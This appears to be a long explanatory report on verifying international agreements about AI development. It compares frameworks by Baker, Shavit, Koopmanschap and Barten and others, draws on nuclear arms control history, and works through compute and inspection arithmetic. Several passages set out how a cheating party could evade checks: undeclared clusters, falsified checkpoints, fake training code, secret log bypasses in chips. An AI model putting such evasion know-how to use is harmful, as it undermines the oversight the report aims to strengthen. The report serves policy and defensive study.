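# Mapping AI development into things that can be verified: layers, signatures and how to rank them

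## What is to be verified: the steps of AI development and the traces they leave

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they agreed to do. Arms control treaties depend on it, as would an agreement between states to limit or declare the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI industry if it cannot trust other states to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage.

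Verification became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when heads of leading AI companies began to ask for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company, Anthropic, and its competitors must improve their models more slowly. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on November 23 for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to evaluate and verify those risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

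An AI system's abilities cannot be photographed, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even developers find many properties of their most advanced models hard to verify directly. A verifier (the state, agency or inspectorate doing the checking) therefore has to rely largely on the chips, buildings, electricity and people around the model.

An *object* is a particular thing that an agreement can name and a verifier can check, such as a chip or a training run. A *signature* is a trace that lets someone detect or measure an object. A *declaration* is what a party reports about its own chips, sites or activities. Declarations give the verifier two tasks, and Baker and colleagues build their framework on this division. The first is to check that the declared activities are what the party claims. The second is to check that the party has no undeclared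 activities, which the verifier must do without a report to start from.

Signatures can be physical, electronic or behavioral. Heat is a physical signature, because a data center turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat and has to get rid of it. The data that thousands of chips send one another over a network is an electronic signature. Behavioral signatures include a company suddenly recruiting engineers who know how to run very large computing clusters, and a released model correctly answering difficult questions in virology.

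### From the chip factory to the users

Developing a language model involves seven layers, where a layer is one stage or ingredient of AI development.

The first layer is chips. Developers train large models on specialized processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Chip sales leave a trail. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage to estimate how many chips the major vendors have sold, without inspecting any sites.

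The chips then go into a facility, usually a data center with its own power supply and cooling plant. Data centers and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure, as Daley notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026). The most obvious trace is the heat leaving the cooling equipment.

The next step is the training run, in which thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up the model. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and this traffic is the run's electronic signature. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would intercept the data passing between chips so that a verifier could check it against what the developer declared.

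A training run uses data such as text, code, images and recordings of earlier models at work. Data is a much harder layer to track, because anyone can copy it. The traces it leaves are mostly paperwork and logs, such as a license a developer bought from a publisher or a record of the files the cluster read. Still, the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts the provenance of training data among the properties that a verifier could check now or in the near future.

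The training run produces the weights, the finished set of numbers, which are stored as a file. Even when the data center that produced it is very large, the file can fit on one ordinary disk. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The developer has to copy the file to the machines that will serve users, and this transfer is a trace, but it is short and easy to confuse with other traffic.

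Deployment is the use of the weights to do work. If the public can use the model, the verifier can find it through its website or programming interface. Many deployments are not public. Baker and colleagues mention disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe internal research as large-scale uses that a check of public products would miss.

The last layer is capabilities, or what the model can do, and its trace is the model's answers to test questions. These answers are in a sense the most direct evidence available, but a dishonest developer might recognize a test from its wording or network address and fake the results, although Baker and colleagues think such recognition may be difficult. The answers also provide little evidence about the model's history. If a model helps with something dangerous, the tester may be unable to tell whether its safeguards were always weak or somebody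 trained them away.

Published frameworks divide the process in other ways, and they use the word "layer" differently. Baker and colleagues use it for sets of checking methods, such as security features in chips or programs for whistleblowers. Most of the frameworks still start from computing power, for reasons the UN Scientific Advisory Board sets out. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, needs a great deal of it. The hardware is bulky enough to detect, physical enough to withhold and regular enough to count, and few companies make it or own it in quantity. The Board also notes that a developer can get around checks based on the chips' location by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

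### Two nuclear precedents

Writers on AI verification borrow heavily from nuclear history, often from two parts of it at once. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear weapons policy, separate the two parts in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026).

One precedent is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Panda and McKeon call *intra*-state verification. Inspectors look inside a country to check whether its civilian nuclear program really is civilian. Their main task is to detect in good time if the state diverts a significant quantity of material that it could turn into weapons. A state that refuses safeguards is in noncompliance, just like one that breaks them.

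The other precedent is *inter*-state arms control, in which states agree on a restriction and each then judges whether the others' observed behavior fits it. Panda and McKeon find that this verification has no general form. Verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, was extremely intrusive, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors that works entirely from a distance.

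An AI agreement would share features with both arms control and IAEA safeguards, which may be why people confuse the two. It resembles arms control because rival states that agreed to declare or limit training runs would keep building AI, much as the nuclear powers kept most of their missiles. But these states would have to count computing time in ordinary commercial data centers, where the same chips can be used to train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. That is closer to the IAEA's problem with uranium. The IAEA's methods may be hard to apply to AI, though, because its inspectors have rights of access that a rival power may never grant.

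Governments also have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, because instruments cannot settle that question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while Washington asked for seven. Neither number was a technical result. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections would have helped, but they would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking. Panda and McKeon conclude from the nuclear record as a whole that technology has limited verification, but politics has been the main obstacle.

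### The worked case

Suppose that a group of states agrees to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and that one party declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents at 20 sites. This example is invented, but it resembles a scenario that Daley examines, in which the United States and China must declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation. Daley presents this as a bargain in which both sides keep developing AI but give up some ability to surprise each other. Other proposals go further. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training.

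A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a run used. FLOP per second measures the speed of computation, just as kilometers measure distance and kilometers per hour measure speed.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Analysts use this unit to add up the capacity of different chips. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out differences in memory and networking, which also affect how well a chip trains models.

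A chip-hour is one H100-equivalent running, or available to run, for one hour.

With these units, the size of a run that just reaches the threshold follows in a few steps:

1. Nvidia lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without the shortcut the speed is half, as the University of Tübingen notes in its own table of specifications, so the peak is about 10^15 FLOP per second.
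2. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The case assumes 40% utilization, which leaves 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.
3. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for a single chip, or about 69 million chip-hours.
4. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours. A developer who wants to finish in that time needs about 32,000 chips.
5. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the run draws about 42 megawatts before cooling. The H100 alone can draw up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest is an allowance for the servers and network equipment around it.
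6. The declared million chips offer 2.16 billion chip-hours over the same 90 days. The run uses about 3.2% of them.

The answer depends on the assumed utilization and the assumed 1.3 kilowatts, as well as on numerical precision. The H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train with 8-bit numbers completes 10^26 operations in half the time. A threshold that counts operations without regard to precision treats the 8-bit and 16-bit runs as equal.

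| Assumption | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 90 days | Power before cooling | Share of declared chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% utilization | 93 million | 43,000 | 56 MW | 4.3% |
| 16-bit, 40% utilization (the worked case) | 69 million | 32,000 | 42 MW | 3.2% |
| 16-bit, 50% utilization | 56 million | 26,000 | 33 MW | 2.6% |
| 8-bit, 40% utilization | 35 million | 16,000 | 21 MW | 1.6% |

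The party in this case is large but far from dominant. Epoch AI estimated the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure dated January 8, 2026 in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so a million is a little under 7% of the total. If the party spreads its chips evenly, each of the 20 sites holds 50,000, and the whole run fits inside one of them with 18,000 chips to spare. The 90-day duration is also a choice. With all million chips, the run would take about 69 hours if the software could keep so many chips busy together, and a verifier who visits once a month could easily miss it.

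The threshold will become outdated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the computing power used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. If that continues, a frontier run will use sixteen times as much computing power in two years, while the threshold stays at 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues avoid a fixed number for this reason and call AI development "large-scale" if it uses thousands of chips over multiple months and those chips are high-end by the standards of the time. They also warn that even knowing with certainty whether a run stayed below some number of operations would not show whether that number was well chosen.

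This case is hard because a run above the threshold would use only 3.2% of the declared chip-hours. If the verifier can account for 95% of those chip-hours, the missing 5% comes to 108 million, enough for one such run and half of another. Baker and colleagues caution that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise, and a forbidden run would be a small violation here. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty in material accounting, where they compare the uranium or plutonium that should be present with what they measure. The verifier's accounting also covers only the 20 sites that the party reported. If the same 32,000 chips were at an undeclared site, a data center that the party has not reported and the verifier does not know of, the declared records would show no discrepancy.

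## Choosing the list of objects: published frameworks compared

The seven layers contain far more than an inspectorate could check, so an agreement has to name which objects to check. Since 2023, researchers have published several frameworks that can help with this choice. Some start from the chips, some from the claim or agreement the verifier has to check, and others from the available methods. The starting point matters because negotiators can easily overlook an object that their framework leaves out.

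Three objects are useful for comparing the frameworks:

- an undeclared cluster of 32,000 chips, which is enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days
- a forbidden run at a declared site (in the worked case, a run above the threshold is forbidden only if the party fails to declare it)
- a copied set of weights that someone has taken out of the developer's data center and is using elsewhere.

### Starting from the chips

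*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) covers evidence of a training run from three places. On the chip, built-in software saves a snapshot of the model's weights at random moments, along with a hash, a short code that identifies the snapshot without revealing it. At the data center, the developer keeps a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier tests whether the training recorded in the transcript would have produced the snapshots. In the supply chain, governments track chips from the factory onward, so the verifier knows which chips exist and can inspect a random sample.

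The sample can be small. Suppose the party in the worked case uses 32,000 of its million chips for a forbidden run, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes.

1. A randomly chosen chip has a 3.2% chance of belonging to the run.
2. A chip in the run has a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot in the past 30 days (1 − e^−3).
3. One inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability of about 3%.
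4. The chance of finding nothing in *n* inspections is about 0.97^*n*, which falls to 10% after roughly 75 inspections.
5. A snapshot from before the run passes 10^26 FLOP proves nothing, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs that reach twice the threshold. On 32,000 chips the second 10^26 operations take another 90 days, so the verifier has to inspect about 25 chips a month.

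Shavit also estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. This would take about 232 people. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

These numbers assume that the verifier has a complete list of chips and that every chip logs its activity accurately. When Shavit wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. These chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect when it is training a model. Some chips would have to be exempt until somebody solves that problem.

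Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also follow the chips, but they sort them by whether anyone is monitoring them. Their principle is that wherever a party has enough computing capacity to break the agreement, that capacity must be inside a "control regime" of monitored facilities. This leaves three sub-problems:

- **Escape from control:** the operator of a monitored facility does something forbidden there.
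- **Uncontrolled acquisition:** newly made chips go somewhere other than a monitored facility.
- **Hidden capacity:** existing chips remain outside the monitored facilities.

The sub-problems affect one another. For example, if the verifier can track every new chip, it only has to search for hidden capacity once, when the agreement begins.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that known methods can prevent escape and uncontrolled acquisition, and that the search for hidden capacity will fail first as forbidden runs get smaller. Their confidence about the first two rests partly on drastic last resorts, such as cutting the power to a monitored facility and halting chip production. Neither is available in the worked case, where the parties have agreed only to declare their runs. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check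 each other's domestic enforcement.

### Starting from the claim or the agreement

Baker and colleagues began with a framework used by the IAEA and modified it until compliance followed logically from its parts. They divide the two tasks of checking declared and undeclared activities into four subgoals:

- **1.A:** The declared uses of computing are accurate, so the developer really did the training or deployment it reported.
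- **1.B:** The declared uses comply with the rules. For example, the model passed the tests that the agreement requires.
- **2.A:** The known sites are accounted for, with no large undeclared use of declared clusters.
- **2.B:** There are no hidden sites or large scattered collections of chips that a party could use for violations.

If all four statements are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place, because every use of computing is either declared, undeclared on chips the verifier knows about, or undeclared on chips it doesn't know about.

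A party that wants to cheat will pick the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught, so the weakest subgoal determines the strength of the whole system. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of detecting a violation under three of the subgoals, but only a 30% chance at a hidden site. Its chance of catching a careful violator is then about 30%, and more inspectors at the declared sites would not raise it.

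Small violations that add up are an exception. In the worked case, a party could do half of a forbidden run in unaccounted-for time at its declared sites and the other half at an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole agreement.

Other researchers have used the subgoals to explain what their own tools cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all traffic into and out of a data center, so that a developer can later show its declared work matches the traffic. The paper explicitly leaves out subgoals 1.B and 2.B, so a government that bought this system would know it still needed another way to look for hidden sites.

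*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from policy goals a verifier might have, such as locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, or confirming that a model's test results are authentic. A final section covers other goals, including oversight of every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart chose their goals mainly to show the range of available methods, so the list may be incomplete.

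Their first goal, locating computing capacity, also shows how the choice of object changes the work. They would mainly track chips, and search for secret data centers as a supplement. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, of which probably only a small fraction contain AI chips, whereas fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. Improvements in distributed training may also let several ordinary-looking sites train one model together.

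In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues start from the type of agreement. They distinguish five families, in which states transfer knowledge, transfer resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies or regulate AI. They consider pooled projects already verifiable, because joint institutions tend to give their members enough information. The worked case belongs to the "regulate" family, where they concluded that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centers but could after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

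Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the near term and think states could verify many agreements very soon if they had the political will. The disagreement probably stems from different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart allow physical inspections to make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that verification must protect those secrets.

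Harack and colleagues also ask which stage of AI development an agreement should govern: training, fine-tuning (later changes to a trained model) or inference (running the model). Rules on training affect every later stage, but they can't separate legitimate from criminal uses of the same capability. For example, a security team and a criminal may ask a model to find the same software flaw.

### Starting from the methods

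Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose cooperation the verifier needs:

- **National technical means** need little or no cooperation from the state under suspicion. They comprise remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Access-dependent methods** are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which the suspected state has to permit.
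- **Hardware-dependent methods** are chips that report their location or signal a forbidden use. They require agreements that include the major chipmakers.

All ten methods are meant to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centers. Wasil and colleagues also give a precedent for each. For data center inspections, they cite the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year.

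The categories overlap. Data center inspections count as access-dependent, but Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden run, which makes the method hardware-dependent too. Whistleblowers count as national technical means, even though a determined state could keep its employees from contacting the verifier.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is organized by hardware mechanism. One entry is a processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could count the operations in a run, identify the training data and show that certain operations did not happen. This arrangement helps engineers decide what to build, but it is less useful for listing the objects to verify, because one device can provide evidence about a training run, its data and the finished model.

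Baker and colleagues also divide the checking methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer includes a method for every subgoal, so a fully developed layer could verify the agreement by itself. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme.

Harack and colleagues, by contrast, use "layer" for a stage of the path from training to deployment. Confusing the two senses can make an agreement look safer than it is. Six layers of methods give the verifier six chances to catch the same violation, but an agreement that covers six stages of development with one method each has no backup if a method fails.

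### Where the three objects fit

| Framework | Divides by | Undeclared cluster of 32,000 chips | Forbidden run at a declared site | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Place where evidence arises | Supply chain | Chip logs and training transcript | No place |
| Wasil and colleagues | Cooperation needed | Unauthorized data center | Unauthorized training | No place |
| Scher and Thiergart | Policy goal | Locating chips | No large training run on known chips | Among "various" goals: knowing every running copy |
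| Baker and colleagues | Claim to verify | 2.B | 2.A if the party leaves it out; 1.A if it reports the run falsely | Covered if used on a large scale; small-scale use mostly out of scope |
| Harack and colleagues | Type of agreement | No family of its own; left mainly to states' own intelligence | Regulation of AI development | Control of model copies, under fine-tuning and deployment |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Whether the chips are under control | Hidden capacity, or uncontrolled acquisition if the chips are new | Escape from control | No place |

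The forbidden run at a declared site fits easily into all six frameworks. The undeclared cluster is harder to classify because it is both a building and a quantity of missing chips. An analyst who treats it as a building will look for power lines and cooling equipment, while one who treats it as missing chips will search sales records.

Three of the frameworks do not cover copied weights. Wasil and colleagues leave unauthorized deployment to future work. The other two track large quantities of specialized chips, and a copied model may not need many. Shavit acknowledges that once a developer has produced a forbidden model, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

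The other three frameworks only partly address the problem. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights inside the data center where the developer trained the model, or in a few other monitored locations. They estimate that the necessary security would take one to five years to develop. Restricting nearly all the world's AI chips to approved models might take two to six years, and it probably wouldn't work for a model that runs well on consumer hardware.

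Harack and colleagues also want to confine copies to a few secure locations. Another option they give is for governed chips to identify each model and run only known ones. Neither option would show what happens on chips outside the system.

Baker and colleagues fully cover a copied model only when someone runs it at large scale. For smaller uses, they suggest on-chip features and network taps might help, for instance by keeping the weights encrypted so that only approved chips can read them. Power meters probably would not help, because a small deployment's power use could fall within their margin of error.

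### What eight proposals cover

Koopmanschap and Barten also used their three sub-problems to compare eight proposals. Four are the works by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The others are by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Miotti and colleagues, and by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the policies into 34 categories and marked each category that a proposal included. Adding up their marks gives these totals:

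| Sub-problem | Categories | Marks | Share of possible marks | Proposals with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from control | 15 | 56 | 47% | 0 |
| Uncontrolled acquisition | 11 | 34 | 39% | 0 |
| Hidden capacity | 8 | 30 | 47% | 2 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on escape and neglect acquisition and hidden capacity. The number of marks supports them, but that number depends on how finely they divided the categories. When marks are counted as a share of those possible, hidden capacity has as high a share as escape, and only acquisition has a lower one. Neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre include any method for finding hidden capacity, which is stronger evidence of neglect.

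On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations are the most common measures, each included in seven proposals. Six include satellite surveillance. Only the plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities, although the control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe depends on this. A mark shows that a proposal includes a measure, not that the measure would work.

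A more serious gap is that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, none of the eight assesses whether its measures would still work if a violation took less computing power. Four of the proposals would prohibit training above a set limit, but they disagree on the limit: 10^24 FLOP for Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 10^25 for Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 for both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre. At the worked case's 40% utilization, a 90-day run needs about 320 chips at the lowest limit and about 320,000 at the highest. An inspectorate that can find the larger cluster may be unable to find the smaller one.

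### Matching the framework to the rule

The best framework depends on what the rule restricts. For a rule about large training runs, the four subgoals of Baker and colleagues are the safest place to start, because they cover all activity, declared or undeclared. Shavit adds a more detailed method for runs at known sites. If the rule limits how much computing capacity a party may have, the three sub-problems of Koopmanschap and Barten fit better, because the verifier mostly needs to know where the chips are.

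The framework by Harack and colleagues suits rules about what people do with a finished model, because it covers fine-tuning and deployment at length. Scher and Thiergart's suits rules that require safety tests, because it addresses how to make sure that the tested model is the one in use. The list by Wasil and colleagues is most helpful before negotiations, when a government needs to know what it could learn if the other side refused all inspections.

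A bad match can lead a verifier to report compliance when it has not looked in the right place. Suppose states ban the deployment of a dangerous model and use Shavit's system to enforce the ban. Inspectors could examine every chip on their list and find nothing wrong while a copy of the model ran on consumer hardware.

Sorting by method can lead to a different mistake, treating the number of methods as a measure of coverage. A government could use all five national technical means and still know little about what happens inside a declared data center because, as Wasil and colleagues note, these means are poor at identifying violations in software.

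Choosing the wrong object can also waste effort. If the parties in the worked case treated every data center as an object, inspectors would spend much of their time at sites with no AI chips. A list based on the four subgoals is shorter: the declared runs, the million declared chips and the hours they run, the 20 sites, and any large cluster elsewhere. The list can leave out copied weights because the agreement does not restrict what a party does with a model after declaring the run. If the parties later add a rule about deployment, they will have to add the weights and a way to track copies.

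## Separating lasting objects from passing events

The verifier in the worked case has years to check some items on its list and only weeks to check others. A chip or a building is a *lasting object*, which exists long enough for someone to inspect it later. A training run is an *event*, which the verifier has to observe before it ends or reconstruct from records.

| Object | How long it lasts | What remains afterwards |
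|---|---|---|
| Building or electrical substation | Years | The structure itself |
| Chip | Years | The chip, with no sign of its past work unless it kept a log |
| Training run | Weeks or months | The weights, and any records the developer kept |
| Evaluation (a test of what a model can do) | Hours | A score, if somebody saved it |
| Weights | As long as anyone keeps a copy | An unknown number of identical copies |

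A chip lasts for years, but each computation it runs is a passing event. Meta's training of Llama 3, for example, occupied 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days, according to figures in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. An inspector who arrived a week after such a run ended could find the same chips in the same racks, being used to answer customers' questions.

Model weights last, but counting copies of them proves little. With missiles, states could at least show that they had destroyed something. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) describes how a party retired a missile silo by removing the cables, cutting the power connections, blowing up the silo and filling the hole with dirt. Deleting a file leaves no comparable evidence, because there may be another copy on a disk elsewhere. Inspectors who find a copy of a forbidden model know that somebody trained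 it, but they can't know whether they have found every copy.

### Counting launchers

Arms control negotiators have often chosen to limit lasting objects because they could see them. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) but set no limit on warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Lowenthal attributes the choice of launchers partly to what each side could monitor.

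The American CORONA satellites of the 1960s took pictures that showed buildings, submarines and aircraft but few technical details, according to The Space Review. That was enough detail to verify launchers. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) recounts that as early as 1965 some American arms control specialists thought they could check a limit on launchers without on-site inspections, which Moscow flatly rejected in 1970. The parties instead relied on national technical means, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things.

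Once a missile was in its silo, nobody could count its warheads from outside. The negotiators of SALT II, the next treaty, therefore agreed on a counting rule under which each missile of a type tested with several warheads would count as carrying the largest number seen in that type's flight tests. A test flight is an event, but the other side could watch it and record the number. According to testimony that Lowenthal cites, a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, so the other side had many chances to watch.

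The rule could greatly overstate how many warheads a party had. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, reportedly carrying three warheads each, or 1,650 in total. It had tested the missile with seven, so a strict count gave 3,850. Lowenthal warned that such a rule would encourage both sides to load every missile to its tested maximum, since the extra warheads would count anyway.

A similar rule for AI would treat each data center as having performed the largest run it could. In the worked case, a site with 50,000 chips can complete about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so all 20 sites would count as having done a run above the threshold. This might be acceptable in an agreement that limits computing capacity, but it is useless in one that requires a party to declare its actual runs.

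### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear test is over almost at once, and its traces fade. *On-site inspection*, from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), explains that aftershocks become rarer every day and that some of the telltale radioactive elements soon decay. Once the treaty is in force, inspectors will have to reach the suspected state's border within six days of a request.

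In the test-ban talks that ended in 1963, it was hard to decide which tremors warranted an on-site inspection. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion when the experts first met in Geneva in 1958, so they had little evidence to work with. Their main criterion was whether the ground first moved upward at every distant station, as they expected after an explosion, or downward at some, as after an earthquake.

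In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that seismologists could not distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Estimates had already started to fall during the talks. In 1962, American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or above, which they then equated with about 19 kilotons.

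The West also lowered its demand for inspections from about twenty a year to seven, as Kennedy and Macmillan reminded Khrushchev in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). Khrushchev still offered three. If inspectors had chosen at random among 10 to 15 unidentified events, three visits would have given them a 20–30% chance of reaching any particular one, and seven visits a 47–70% chance. Their real chances would probably have been better, because they would have picked the most suspicious events.

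Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to get around the impasse by changing how the sides counted inspections. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in two remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, where inspectors would see little of military value. He proposed a five-year quota of 15 inspections for the whole country and 10 more for the Kuriles. This averaged five a year but let the United States use up to seven in a suspicious year.

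None of this produced a comprehensive ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Yet Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability Washington had wanted. Today's monitoring network reliably detects all but the smallest tests, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024). An event nobody can verify during negotiations may become verifiable within a few years, so an AI agreement should leave room to add verification methods later.

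### What random visits can catch

Suppose inspectors in the worked case visit 2 of the 20 sites each month, chosen at random. They are looking for an undeclared three-month training run at one site and an unreported hall that the party has built at another.

1. In any month, a given site has a 10% chance of a visit and a 90% chance of none.
2. The chance that inspectors visit the right site at least once during the run is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%.
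3. The hall is there for 60 monthly rounds in its first five years. The chance of at least one visit is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8%.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors draw new sites every month, that the operator cannot predict the draw, and that the run stays at one site and continues during a visit. It also assumes that the site is on the verifier's list, because a hall at an undeclared site could stand for fifty years without a visit.

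The most doubtful assumption is that inspectors will recognize a violation when they see it. An extra building is hard to miss if they have a site plan. But an undeclared training run looks much like a declared one because both use the same hardware, so inspectors would have to compare the work in progress with the declaration. The last column of this table gives the results if they recognize a violation on only half of their visits.

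| What the inspectors are looking for | Chance if they always recognize it | Chance if they recognize it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation completed in one day | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A three-month run | 27% | 14% |
| A three-month run, with records kept for a year afterwards | 79% | 54% |
| A new hall, over five years | 99.8% | 95% |

Poor recognition almost halves the chance of catching the run but hardly matters for the hall, because inspectors get many more chances to notice it. More visits would help with the run, but for a 90% chance of being at the right site, inspectors would have to visit 11 of the 20 sites every month. That is 132 visits a year, compared with the 18 that New START allowed.

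Permanent instruments avoid the problem of timing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that continuous power monitoring catches most training runs within a day, even if the operator tries to disguise them. Without such monitoring, the verifier needs evidence that remains after the run ends.

### Turning a run into a record

The third row of the table shows how much records can help. If a site keeps records for a year after a three-month run, inspectors have 15 months in which to find the evidence. If it keeps them for two years, the chance of a visit in time rises to 94%. This requires no more inspectors, but it does depend on the records being complete and unfalsified.

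A developer can keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. For a declared run, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints over 90 days, about one every two hours, and has falsified a tenth of the intervals. Repeating the training for 22 intervals gives the verifier a 90% chance of picking at least one falsified interval, and takes about 1.5 million chip-hours, or 2.2% of the run. If only one interval is falsified, the verifier has a 2.2% chance of picking it.

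Repeating an interval of training can still mislead the verifier. Training is seldom perfectly reproducible, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues also describe a fake training program that copies precomputed weights out of its "data" instead of learning anything. Running it would produce exactly the expected result, so the verifier has to examine the code as well.

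*OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, assumes that the random selection of training intervals to check happens only after the provider has finished training and committed to its records. A provider who knew the selection in advance could prepare honest records for those intervals alone. The scheme also assumes that the provider keeps the evidence, and it does not keep the data private in a dispute.

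Checkpoints cover only the runs that a developer admits to. To find the others, the verifier needs a log that the developer can't edit, such as the random snapshots of weights that Shavit proposes. The timing is random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. The chip either stores a hash of each snapshot in memory that only its built-in software can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. An inspector can then check the log against the developer's training transcript months after the run.

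The verifier must then trust the chip and its manufacturer. Shavit acknowledges that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to spot the damage, which would be nearly impossible to hide after most such attacks. A chipmaker working with the developer could also write software with a secret way to turn off the log. Scher and Thiergart estimate that logging on individual chips would take one to five years to develop, but think it is worth trying on existing chips.

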